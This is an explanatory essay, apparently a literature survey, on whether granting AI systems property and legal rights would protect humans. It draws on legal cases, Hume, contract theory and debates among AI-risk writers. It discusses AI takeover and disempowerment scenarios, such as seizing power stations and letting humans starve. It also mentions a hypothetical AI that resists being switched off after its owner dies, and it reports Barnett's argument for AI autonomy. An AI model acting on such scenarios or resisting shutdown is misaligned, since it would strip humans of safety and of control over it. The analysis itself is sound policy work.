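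If an AI system wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips, it will not want to waste them on controlling robots that look after its servers. It can instead hire humans, who do not need AI chips to live, and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. But if it is short of energy, human workers would use up energy it needs. It would do better to seize the power stations and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable system might solve the shortage by building fusion reactors. Perhaps it would, but human safety would still depend on which resource happened to be scarce.

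The cost of fighting gives AI systems another reason for restraint. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from war, so both would prefer any peace that gave them more. If the AI systems had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% and humans 4%. Both sides would still prefer a settlement to war, but humans might have to accept one that left them with little more than 4%. An AI system that could win quickly and without damage would not have this reason to settle.

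### Owners who do no work

Assadi thinks humans could be safe living entirely off income from their property, with nothing to sell, because every other owner would have a stake in keeping that property secure.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything apart from federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They hold back partly because they are fond of Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Owners elsewhere would fear being next, and would work and invest less.

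He points to Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated factories, requisitioned crops and tried to do away with money. In the interview with Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. There was also a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain all of that. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were using it to produce things, so their failure is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone robbed owners who produced nothing.

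Assadi answers that today's useful AI systems may become obsolete too. If they help establish a rule that the useless lose their property, better systems may later apply it to them. He also denies that respect for property comes from human nature. Hunter-gatherers commonly expect a successful hunter to share the kill, and may mock, shun or even murder one who refuses. If humans learned to respect property because it was useful, AI systems might do so for the same reason. Even a system that cared only about making paperclips could earn wages and use them to buy paperclips.

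#### Why the argument needs gradual progress

The argument fails if a single AI system can quickly outgrow the whole economy, because such a system would not need other producers or have to worry about who might lose legal protection next. Assadi considers this unlikely. He uses *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. AI systems that do research could improve themselves faster and faster if *r* is above 1, but their progress would slow down if it is below 1. He thinks there may be about a 50% chance that *r* was above 1 in recent AI progress, when supplies of chips and data were growing. In a sudden takeoff, the supply of chips would be fixed and the systems would have to generate their own data. He puts the chance of a takeoff driven by software at 5 to 10%.

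Otherwise he expects AI systems to join the economy piecemeal, because their strengths and weaknesses differ from those of humans. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, the best systems could solve mathematical olympiad problems but struggled to book flights. After working with humans for a long time, AI systems would still be using human property rules when human work lost its value.

Many AI systems acting together could do as much harm as a single powerful one. Assadi doubts that they would manage to coordinate, since even perfectly rational parties hide information from one another and have trouble binding themselves to promises. He admits that AI systems will probably coordinate better than humans do.

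#### The estimates

Filan asked Assadi how likely human extinction or enslavement would be if AI systems had property rights. Assadi said between 5 and 10%, and perhaps twice that without them. The risk that remains with property rights comes largely from a sudden takeoff, which they cannot prevent. He gave these rough guesses hesitantly, in conversation. They are useful mainly for showing that one of the idea's strongest supporters expects property rights to halve the danger but still leave a good deal of it.

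He would not give rights to present systems such as Claude Opus 4.5, only to later ones whose desires stay much the same from one situation to the next. Those systems could refuse work, earn wages and own land or shares. Humans would no longer own the systems but could still own almost anything else, including chip suppliers and the companies that train AI.

### What the law says now

Current law is far from these proposals. The owner of an AI system may copy, change or delete it at will, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* points out. At least three American states have expressly ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three statutes exclude animals as well. Federal appeals courts have held that an AI system cannot be the inventor named on a patent (2022) or the author of a copyrighted work (2025). The European Parliament suggested a status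 of "electronic persons" in 2017, but the European Union never made it law.

Ownership is harder to settle when nobody knows where a system came from. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that collects news articles, emails them to subscribers and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, it could keep earning money that nobody could easily tax. Fagan would apply two old property rules. Accession gives an owner whatever comes from the thing owned, as a cow's owner gets the calf, so it could settle who owns an AI system that another system creates. First possession, the rule that gave the dead fox to the man who killed it, gives an ownerless thing to whoever takes control of it. Fagan would use it for many untraceable systems, with bounties if necessary to encourage people to capture them.

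AI systems cannot simply take over an ordinary company either. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors to be natural persons. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The proposal is partly an answer to a practical problem. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in several systems from other companies, and together they break into a defence contractor's network. By the time the police arrive, some of the systems no longer exist. It isn't clear which system broke the law, or which copy would own a bank account if AI systems could have one.

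An A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an act would count as the company's only if it was done with that certificate. The human owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other systems. The managers would need the company's money and computing time to pursue their goals, so they would be careful about which systems they trusted with these resources. A court could then influence the managers' behaviour by fining the company. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go broke, leaving those whose managers work together towards the same goals.

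An A-corp gives AI systems less than Assadi would, because humans own its shares. The owners could presumably take the profits or close the company, so its AI managers might have less to lose from a rebellion. But companies in which humans and AI systems share an interest would weaken the division between humans and AI that worries Grace. The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah statutes reinforce that division.

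### Whether rights would make AI systems too powerful

AI systems might spend their money on chips, weapons or political influence until they no longer needed humans or the law. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but argue that rights would reduce the risk overall. Weak systems could do little harm with money, because humans would still control them. Overwhelmingly powerful ones could destroy humanity with or without rights. So rights matter for the systems in between, which in the model attack almost at once if they have no rights. On this argument, rights at worst postpone a war, but the delay could still make things worse if the systems used it to become unbeatable.

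To prevent that, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far an offence helped a system to escape control, even if the offence had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein would also refuse AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or have extensive privacy, but they take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. Humans could prepare ways to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that they could respond to an attack in a way that harmed AI systems more than people.

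The reply depends on the assumption that war is almost certain without rights. If humans could keep moderately powerful AI systems under control for some time, they would have more to lose by letting those systems build up wealth. Salib and Goldstein also say that granting rights too early is not very risky, because people would unite to revoke them if AI systems did something frightening. But the rights keep the peace only if AI systems believe that humans will honour them, and a system that expected to lose its rights because other systems had misbehaved would have less reason to believe this.

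Filan also objects that companies may stop building AI systems if the systems can keep their own wages. Assadi replies that companies would train systems to want to hand most of the money back, and so would have a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their makers intend. If they couldn't solve it, he says, letting systems keep their wages would in effect pause the building of AI. Filan points out that a company able to train such systems could probably make them safe without property rights. Assadi agrees that property rights would add much less to human safety if companies could keep training systems this way indefinitely, but he expects the systems' values to drift. He also suggests a compromise that lets the company keep a share of what its system earns.

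Assadi thinks AI systems will end up with most of the world's property almost regardless of what people do, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest them. But this can only happen if the AI systems themselves are paid. Without rights, their wages would go to their human owners for as long as those owners stayed in control.

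## The case that the protection would not last

Writers who doubt that the law would keep protecting humans describe two ways the protection could end. AI systems could openly break the law or rewrite it to protect only themselves. Or everyone could keep obeying the law while human property bought less and less and human votes lost their effect. The reasoning behind the first possibility is much older than AI.

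### Creatures too weak to resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argues that people have rules of justice only because the rules are useful. By justice he mostly means respect for property and promises. To support this, he imagines situations in which the rules would be useless. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would call anything their own. If people cared about strangers as much as themselves, neighbours would not need to mark the boundary between their fields. After a shipwreck, survivors seize whatever might save them without asking who owns it, and nobody calls that a crime. He thinks the duty to follow the rules disappears in each case because they are no longer useful.

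He then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He says that humans ought to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." People could take what they wanted from such creatures without ever suffering for it, so they would have no use for a rule against taking it.

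Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans, impressed by their own superiority, were tempted to imagine that American Indians were in it too, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong, but their mistake did as much damage as if they had been right. The example also casts doubt on his expectation that weaker creatures would be treated gently, because the Europeans abandoned kindness along with justice.

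Women are his partial exception. In many countries, he writes, men had reduced women to something like slavery and barred them from owning property. He thought men were strong enough to maintain this if they united, but that women could usually win over enough of them to gain a share of their rights. He was too optimistic, since English common law put most of a wife's property in her husband's hands for more than a century after he wrote. Still, he describes how a weaker group can gain protection by making friends and allies within the stronger one. Grace similarly hopes that trade and friendship would keep AI systems from uniting against humans.

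Hume added the condition of rough equality in 1751. His earlier *Treatise* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as the conditions for justice. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), thinks he added it because he had been considering the position of women. She also points out that children have rights under laws they had no part in making, so creatures too weak to help make the rules need not go without protection. On her more charitable reading, Hume's condition means only that the weak cannot depend on the rules of the strong to cover them.

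Even that milder claim is worrying for humans, because property that depends on the power to make resentment felt becomes insecure once AI systems have nothing to fear or gain from humans. But Hume discusses creatures that were weak from the start, not a group that wrote the rules while it was strong and became weak later. His argument therefore does not settle how long old rules can survive after they stop being useful to the strong.

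### Drawing the line at reason

Other philosophers leave animals outside justice for a different reason, which would not exclude weak humans. Peter Carruthers defends this view in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue* (1992). Contractualists hold that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on for dealing with each other. In John Rawls's version, the agents choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or place in society, so none can tilt the rules in their own favour. Carruthers argues that agents choosing rules to protect themselves would give direct rights only to rational agents. He assumes for the sake of argument that no animal is one.

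The philosopher Tom Regan objected that the agents should not know their own species either, in which case they would protect every species equally. Another suggestion is that some of the agents could speak for animals, as a lawyer might speak for a dog in a dispute over a will. Carruthers answers that humans constructed morality so that they could live together, and that extending it to animals would leave no explanation of where it came from or why anyone should care about it. He adds that if animals could have representatives, so could mountains and ancient buildings.

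He allows animals some indirect protection. A dog's owner may have a duty not to harm it because other people care about it, just as the owner of a fine old building may have a duty not to wreck it. But this gives people no reason to stop anything that happens out of sight. On his account, someone upset by factory farming can fairly be told not to think about it, and he admits it is hard to explain why torturing a cat at home would be wrong.

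Humans would do much better under this theory than under Hume's, since they would still be rational agents however weak they became. But it is hard to explain why AI systems would follow it. Carruthers thinks people respect each other because they have an innate wish to justify their actions to others, which evolution favoured because it helped the species survive. AI systems do not share that history. Developers might be able to train a similar wish into them, but human safety would then depend on the systems having good values, and supporters of the reply from law hoped to avoid that dependence.

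Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, thinks that contract theorists confuse who frames the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. Someone who could never help write the rules may still have a claim under them. One of her examples is Sesha Kittay, a woman with cerebral palsy and a severe mental disability, who will never walk, talk or read and needs others to wash and dress her. Sesha has nothing to bargain with, but Nussbaum thinks a society that designed its institutions without her in mind would be unjust.

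Some contract theorists accept the harsher conclusion. David Gauthier holds that people who lower a society's average well-being are not party to the moral relationships that a bargain creates. He makes an exception for the elderly because they earned their care through earlier work. Humans might hope for the same exception because they built the AI systems that would support them. But young workers have further reasons to look after the old, since the old include their own parents and they expect to be old themselves one day. AI systems would lack the second of these reasons because they will never be elderly humans, although, as Assadi says, they may expect to become obsolete.

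Nussbaum believes that people cooperate out of love, compassion and a desire for justice as well as for advantage. American law gives her some support. In 1975 Congress gave children with mental disabilities an enforceable right to free and suitable schooling, although the children had no power to demand it. Their parents and other advocates had already won two court cases. The law can therefore protect people who have no power of their own if somebody stronger cares about them. That would help humans only if some powerful AI systems cared about them.

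### The hen's eggs and the city of mice

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there would be a society of AI systems for humans to belong to. One system might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They consider this hard to predict, but think a plan for human safety should not depend on AI systems having trouble working together.

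Suppose there were many AI systems, and they did want property rights. Two of them could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiated a trade, which would give each security against an equal. If they also agreed that most of the Earth belonged to humans, both would give up a great deal and get nothing in return unless humans could fight back.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system that robbed humans would have little reason to worry that other systems would see it as a thief and refuse to deal with it. They compare the system to a man who takes a hen's eggs. His neighbours can still trust him with their own eggs, because the rule they care about covers only people. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds, and then they would not need to judge a system's honesty by how it treats humans.

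The example works partly because no one ever thought the hen owned the eggs, whereas AI systems would have to stop following rules they had started out under. Yudkowsky and Soares give a second example that is closer to the AI case. In an imaginary city, mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. By law, most of the property belongs to the mice, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They cannot say when or how, but they think an arrangement in which the weak command the strong is too unstable to last.

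Something like this happened on a small scale when a judge lawfully cut the trust fund of Trouble, Leona Helmsley's dog. But babies who inherit fortunes often keep them, although they understand money no better than a dog does. Unlike the mice, a baby has relatives who may go to court if a trustee steals the money, and judges who think of the baby as one of their own kind.

Humans also differ from mice in understanding the laws that protect them. They could notice a theft, complain about it and hire AI lawyers, but this would help less as the gap in ability between humans and AI widened. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that humans would seem little more than statues to a system that thought fast enough. People might then learn of a rule change long after it was too late to object.

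### Institutions that no longer need people

Humans could also lose control without any AI system stealing from them or plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think this could happen even if each system did what its operator asked. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has needed people to run it.

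People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. The buyers can pay because most of them have jobs too. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

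Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. This need also limited what rulers could do, since police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while a crowd overthrows the government. Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when rulers need people less. Their rulers can raise money without taxing citizens and use it to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else.

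But even an oil state needs human soldiers. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies and used AI systems as police would need almost nothing from its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. A frail ninety-year-old homeowner would still have her title deed, and perhaps her vote, but the state would lose little by ignoring either.

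People might see this coming and still fail to stop it. A company that had humans check every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that kept AI out of its army would fear countries that didn't. Fixing one problem could make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would be poor, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

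Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich but have little say in anything. In the worse one, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop making goods that only humans need. People might then live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they do not understand or influence.

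The argument is mostly theoretical, since no government has ever been able to do without people. Oil states show that rulers can become less accountable when they depend less on their citizens, but not how far this would go. Courts and elections might also keep some of their force out of habit, though it is hard to guess how much protection that would give. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

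### Whether owners would keep their power

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that humans could keep their influence by owning the AI economy and living off the income. He compares humanity to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who had most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began but over the next century or two lost their dominance.

One reason he gives is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. People who own houses and shares in today's companies could similarly find that the wealth of an AI economy lies in things they never bought. They could try to invest in everything, but buying a share of every start-up is hard, and a new company that grows fast enough can pay for its own expansion without selling shares.

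Owners also have trouble collecting all the income that their property makes possible. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a rent that left the tenant with very little. A landlord who rented land to an industrialist knew much less about what the factory would earn, so the industrialist kept more of the profit. Similarly, a human who rented computer chips to an AI system for $100 an hour might not know whether the system was making $105 an hour with them or $200.

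Small losses of this kind add up. If 1% of all wealth passes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners have 99% after one round and just under half after 69. Fast growth would make each round shorter. Millidge adds that shareholders often have little control over a company because its managers know far more about it. The gap in knowledge would be much wider if the managers were AI systems.

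His argument is weaker if AI systems cannot own anything. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, borrows the comparison with aristocrats, and Lukas Finnveden challenged the comparison in the discussion that followed. Finnveden pointed out that industrial newcomers gained their share of wealth by working for wages, whereas humans will start with all the wealth and AI systems with none. He argued that people would rather use obedient systems than pay independent ones. Even independent systems would have nothing left to save, because they would compete with huge numbers of copies, some willing to work for just their running costs.

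Barnett replied that AI systems might earn more than their running costs until there were enough of them to fill the labour market. Some might also become independent by accident. For instance, if a billionaire's AI system kept running after he died, it might go on doing what it thought he would have wanted and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

Finnveden's objection seems right as long as humans can make AI systems that reliably serve their owners. Such systems could find new investments for their owners and monitor the managers, which would answer most of Millidge's reasons. But most people could still lose their share of the economy to the few humans who owned the best systems. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that pursue their own goals over long periods, and would like to stop people from building them.

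### Losing ground within the law

A made-up example shows how much the division of wealth could change without any theft. Suppose humans start with 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth and AI systems have the other 10. Human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 15%. After *t* years, humans have 90 × 1.03^*t* and AI systems have 10 × 1.15^*t*. Suppose also that the price of land rises in proportion to total wealth, since the amount of land is fixed.

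| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share | Land humans could buy, compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 121 | 40 | 75% | 83% |
| 20 | 163 | 164 | 50% | 55% |
| 30 | 218 | 662 | 25% | 28% |

After 30 years humans are about 2.4 times as rich, and could probably buy much more of anything that AI systems had made cheap. But total wealth is 8.8 times as large and land prices have risen in proportion, so humans can buy about 72% less land than before.

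The result depends on the gap between the growth rates. If human wealth grew by 14% a year instead of 3%, humans would still have 87% of the total after 30 years, so it matters a great deal whether ordinary savers can invest in whatever is growing fastest. Spending could also create a gap. If both groups earned 15% a year on their investments, but people spent four-fifths of that income and AI systems reinvested all of theirs, human wealth would still grow by only 3%. People who live on investment income have to spend some of it, so some gap seems likely.

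Being outbid would first hurt tenants and young people who had not inherited a home. Owners could refuse to sell, and would get richer on paper as prices rose. But some would sell, and this would affect other people. If farmers sold their fields to AI companies for data centres, every sale would be voluntary, yet food would become more expensive for people who had never owned a field.

Owners who stayed put could still face rising taxes, because many governments tax land or buildings according to their value. Suppose a tax on the value of a family's land takes 10% of the family's income in year 0, and the income then grows by 3% a year. If land prices rose as in the example, the same tax rate would take 36% of the income after 30 years and all of it after about 41. The family could sell the land for a high price, but would then have to find somewhere else to live in the same market.

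Lawmakers could also change the rules. Hume observed that governments open private granaries in a shortage without asking the owners, and he thought this fair even among equals. A government that relied on AI systems could do the same with human-owned power stations, or raise land taxes until people had to sell. AI systems could bring this about without the vote if legislators already depended on them for advice and on AI companies for revenue.

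### Whether a smaller share is a harm

Barnett agrees that humans will probably lose most of their share of wealth and influence, but denies that this has to be bad. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from what he calls peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose their dominance but keep their rights and live alongside AI systems. He would not call it peaceful if AI systems stole humanity's wealth and left people poor, or heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive.

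He points out that many aristocrats did well out of industrialisation, some by investing in it and others just by living in a richer society. Most of the new wealth was not taken from them. By that standard, humans in the example would be better off after 30 years.

Barnett also makes a moral argument. People let children grow up, become powerful and eventually take over from their elders. If an AI system had the kind of mind that entitles a human adult to freedom, he sees no good reason to refuse it the same chance just because it is made of different material. He asks readers to imagine parents who had their children genetically engineered to serve them and forcibly rewrote the children's wishes whenever these got in the way. Most people would find that horrifying, and he thinks current plans for controlling AI are uncomfortably similar. He accepts that there are practical reasons to extend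 freedoms to AI systems slowly.

Guillaume Corlouer replied that AI systems might plan and reason without being conscious, in which case it could be a mistake to give up human influence for their sake. Barnett is inclined to think that a being with meaningful preferences matters morally, whether or not it feels pleasure and pain as humans do. Another commenter noted that developers shape those preferences, and thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, would have signed away any legal rights it had been given if Anthropic had asked nicely.

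Kulveit and colleagues would count even a comfortable version of this future as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. Barnett cares more about how individuals fare, and there his case is strongest for goods that AI systems can make more of, such as medicines and entertainment. It is weaker for land, where a person's share of total wealth can matter more than how much wealth they have. He rules out the worst outcomes partly by definition, since a transition that left people destitute would not count as peaceful. Whether the transition stayed peaceful would depend increasingly on the AI systems, because humans, with a small and shrinking share of power, would become less able to enforce the terms.

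## Why animals were left outside the law

The fate of animals is a warning to humans only if whatever kept animals outside the law could also put humans outside it. There are four common explanations: animals cannot communicate or make agreements, they do not follow rules in how they treat others, they cannot make those who exclude them suffer for it, and humans do not value them enough. Hens fit all four, so they cannot show which one matters. People and animals that fit only some of the explanations are more useful for this.

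### What a million ants could earn

People who expect powerful AI systems to trade with humans are often told that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks the usual reasoning behind this reply, that ants have nothing worth buying and that people would simply take it if they did, is broadly wrong. Ants could clear the insides of pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks and chase other insects off crops. People can't get most of this work by force, because attacking the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

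Grace estimates what the ants would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 of sugar. She raises this to $5 because ants that forage for themselves usually collect more than they eat. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor probably weigh less than a bread roll (about 50 grams), so the colony could sweep the cafeteria for $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. These are guesses, but sweeping floors is also one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage.

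On this account, people don't hire ants because they have no way to give ants instructions or make them promises. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes ago. Even a crude message, such as an offer of honey in the garden if the ants left the house, would help both sides. AI systems can already talk to people, so Grace concludes that communication won't be an obstacle between people and AI.

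However, people who could communicate with ants could threaten them as well as make them offers. Nobody can force an ant to clean a pipe today, because the ant would not connect the punishment with the pipe. A colony that understood wages would also understand a threat to pour boiling water into its nest, and that threat would cost less than $5. One of Grace's examples of a useful message is "go over there and we won't kill you". The ants would be better off for hearing it, but they would still be forced to leave and would own nothing afterwards.

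Grace also concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to humans. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. She points out that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while. Even someone with no skills can agree to move out of the way, which saves the other side the trouble of removing them. But nobody would pay more for that than removal would cost, which could be very little for a powerful AI system.

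### Agreements that humans could not join

Assadi uses Grace's ants to argue that animals are a poor guide to how AI would treat humans. In the interview with Filan, he adds that people would happily give mosquitoes artificial blood in exchange for not biting, if mosquitoes could understand the offer. Filan thinks this makes the comparison closer, because to a very capable AI system, humans might be creatures that could invent the joint-stock company but can't grasp anything better. The work the system wanted done might be too complicated to explain to them.

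Assadi answers with the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, its internal software or its ways of monitoring productivity, and might not even after ten years of lessons. Yet Amazon does not take his property. Filan generalizes that people can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, and that the basic level is enough to keep them alive and make them rich by their own standards. Assadi agrees, provided that both sides started in the same property system.

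The example of the ice cream seller and Amazon shows that a wide gap in sophistication need not lead to robbery. But the police protect the seller, and Amazon is much weaker than the state. His position would be more like that of humans living alongside advanced AI if Amazon also supplied the police and judges.

Filan also doubts that humans have already found every important way of making agreements. Language was a huge advance that other animals never made, and it would be an odd coincidence if no further advance were possible. One candidate is accurately simulating a possible partner. Assadi says he would love to test a future business partner in a thousand imaginary situations to see whether the partner would defraud him. AI systems that could do this with each other might not bother making agreements with anyone they couldn't simulate.

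Assadi finds the worry reasonable and gives four replies:

- There may be no further leap, only steadily better communication.
- A leap may not matter between parties who already share a system of property, as with Amazon and the ice cream seller.
- Some AI systems may be unable to make the leap, and they would have reason to oppose a rule that stripped everyone like them of property.
- Humans may be able to improve themselves enough to join in. A digital copy of a human brain, for example, could be about as easy to simulate as an AI system.

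The last reply is more doubtful than it looks, because engineers can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains didn't evolve to be. Assadi says a high cost of upgrading humans might be a reason not to employ them, but wouldn't be enough to justify taking their property. That is true if AI systems have some other reason to leave the property alone. Neither he nor Filan can describe the next leap in detail, and Filan says it would be strange if they could, since by definition humans would struggle to understand it.

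### Pigs and the rule against killing

Animals do seem to understand one relevant rule, the rule against killing. Filan points out that they plainly don't want to be killed, and humans kill them anyway. If people extended agreements to anyone who could understand them, pigs should at least be safe from slaughter.

Assadi replies that animals don't follow the rule themselves. They kill each other, and feral pigs and cattle sometimes kill people. He thinks chickens don't kill people only because they are too weak, and that chickens the size of dinosaurs certainly would. He finds it more plausible that many people would be vegetarian in a world where no animal attacked another, though he says he has no idea what would happen.

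Some animals return favours. Vampire bats regurgitate blood to feed hungry companions, and tend to favour those that have fed them before. Humans have not given the bats rights for this, but the bats reciprocate only with each other, so their case doesn't show how humans would treat an animal that kept its side of a bargain with people. Sheepdogs and carthorses are closer to that, and their owners have always been free to sell them or put them down.

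Assadi argues that AI systems will spare humans because they fear that if they don't, stronger AI systems will treat them the same way. Filan's better objection is that, by this reasoning, people should be sparing pigs today in case AI later follows their example, and they aren't. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas AI systems will know from the start that better AI systems are coming. He also wonders whether he should go back to being vegetarian. But Filan notes that most people who work on the risks of AI eat meat, and they have thought about future AI more than almost anyone. That counts somewhat against Assadi, although one person's diet sets very little precedent, and many of these people may doubt that AI systems would care how humans had treated pigs.

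Reciprocity could still matter in a negative way. Assadi says that if humans were carrying out terrorist attacks on AI systems, he would not be at all optimistic about what would happen to the humans.

### Monkeys with money

In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that nobody had ever seen one dog make a fair exchange of bones with another. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) showed in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases* that some animals can learn to do something similar with people. They taught six capuchins, small South American monkeys, to buy food with metal discs. None had been in a trading experiment before.

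Each monkey entered a box alone, with an experimenter on either side. Each experimenter held food in one hand and stretched out the other, empty hand. The monkey took a disc from a tray and put it in one of the empty hands, and that experimenter gave it the food. It usually had 12 discs per session. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that preferred one of them had to follow that person across the box.

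In a test of prices, three of the monkeys could at first trade a disc for one piece of apple or one piece of another food, either grape or gelatin. The experimenters then doubled the apple to two pieces per disc and cut the monkeys' budgets to nine or ten discs, so that they could afford roughly what they had been buying before.

| Monkey | Share of discs spent on apple, before and after | Pieces of apple bought, before and after |
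|---|---|---|
| FL | 47%, then 69% | 5.6, then 13.8 |
| NN | 42%, then 64% | 5.0, then 12.8 |
| AG | 51%, then 50% | 6.1, then 9.0 |

FL and NN clearly responded to the lower price. AG got more apple only because each disc bought more of it, and may not have noticed the change.

In a later test, five monkeys chose between two experimenters who each handed over one piece of apple. One experimenter showed them one piece, while the other showed them two and then took one away. The monkeys chose the experimenter who showed one piece in 79% of trades. People also tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so the monkeys shared some of the attitude that makes humans care about keeping what they have.

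Chen and colleagues were studying decisions, not law, but their capuchins make a useful test. The monkeys could recognise an offer, compare prices and pay, yet they remained laboratory animals. The experimenters honoured the trades because they wanted good data, and a monkey that felt cheated could have done nothing about it. Still, each trade was over in seconds, and no capuchin promised to do something later, as contracts often require.

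### People who could bargain

Enslaved people could make agreements. They spoke their owners' language, understood wages and law, and often had skills that their owners lacked. If animals were left outside the law because they could not make agreements, the law should have protected enslaved people.

Dred Scott sued for his freedom because his former master had taken him to live where Congress had banned slavery. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Scott could not sue in a federal court, because no descendant of enslaved Africans could be a citizen of the United States. Taney wrote that when the country was founded, white people had long regarded Black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect", and had bought and sold them whenever it was profitable. He added that the number of slaves in each colony depended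 on how profitable slave labour was there. Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* notes that Taney also denied Congress the power to ban slavery in the territories, because a ban would violate owners' property rights. Secure property therefore helped those who already counted as owners, as it did in the case of Happy the elephant.

Some slaves traded with their owners, or said they had. The U.S. Supreme Court decided one such claim in *Hall v. United States* (1875), ten years after slavery ended. Hall, who had lived as a slave on a Mississippi plantation since 1844, said he had raised hogs there and sold them to his owner, Benjamin Roach, for cotton. Union troops took the cotton in 1863, and both Hall and Roach's estate claimed the proceeds. The evidence conflicted, and Hall had once admitted that the cotton wasn't his, but the Court did not need to decide whether the sale had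 happened. It held that a slave was "incapable of entering into any contract", even a marriage, so any bargain between the two men was void.

Reciprocity also doesn't explain why enslaved people had almost no rights. Federal law set a prison sentence of two to ten years for "any person" who stole a letter from the mail, and a Virginia jury convicted Amy, an enslaved woman, under it. Her owner's lawyer argued in *United States v. Amy* (1859) that she was legally property and not a person. The court, with Taney as one of its two judges, held that slaves were both persons and property and that the statute applied to her. Amy bore the legal duties that New York judges later said Tommy the chimpanzee lacked, but she still had almost no rights.

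These cases also undermine Grace's suggestion that stealing cannot usually replace trade. Slaveholders took skilled work by force, which was possible because the people they threatened understood them. Because enslaved people were useful, slaveholders had a reason to keep them alive, but also to keep them enslaved.

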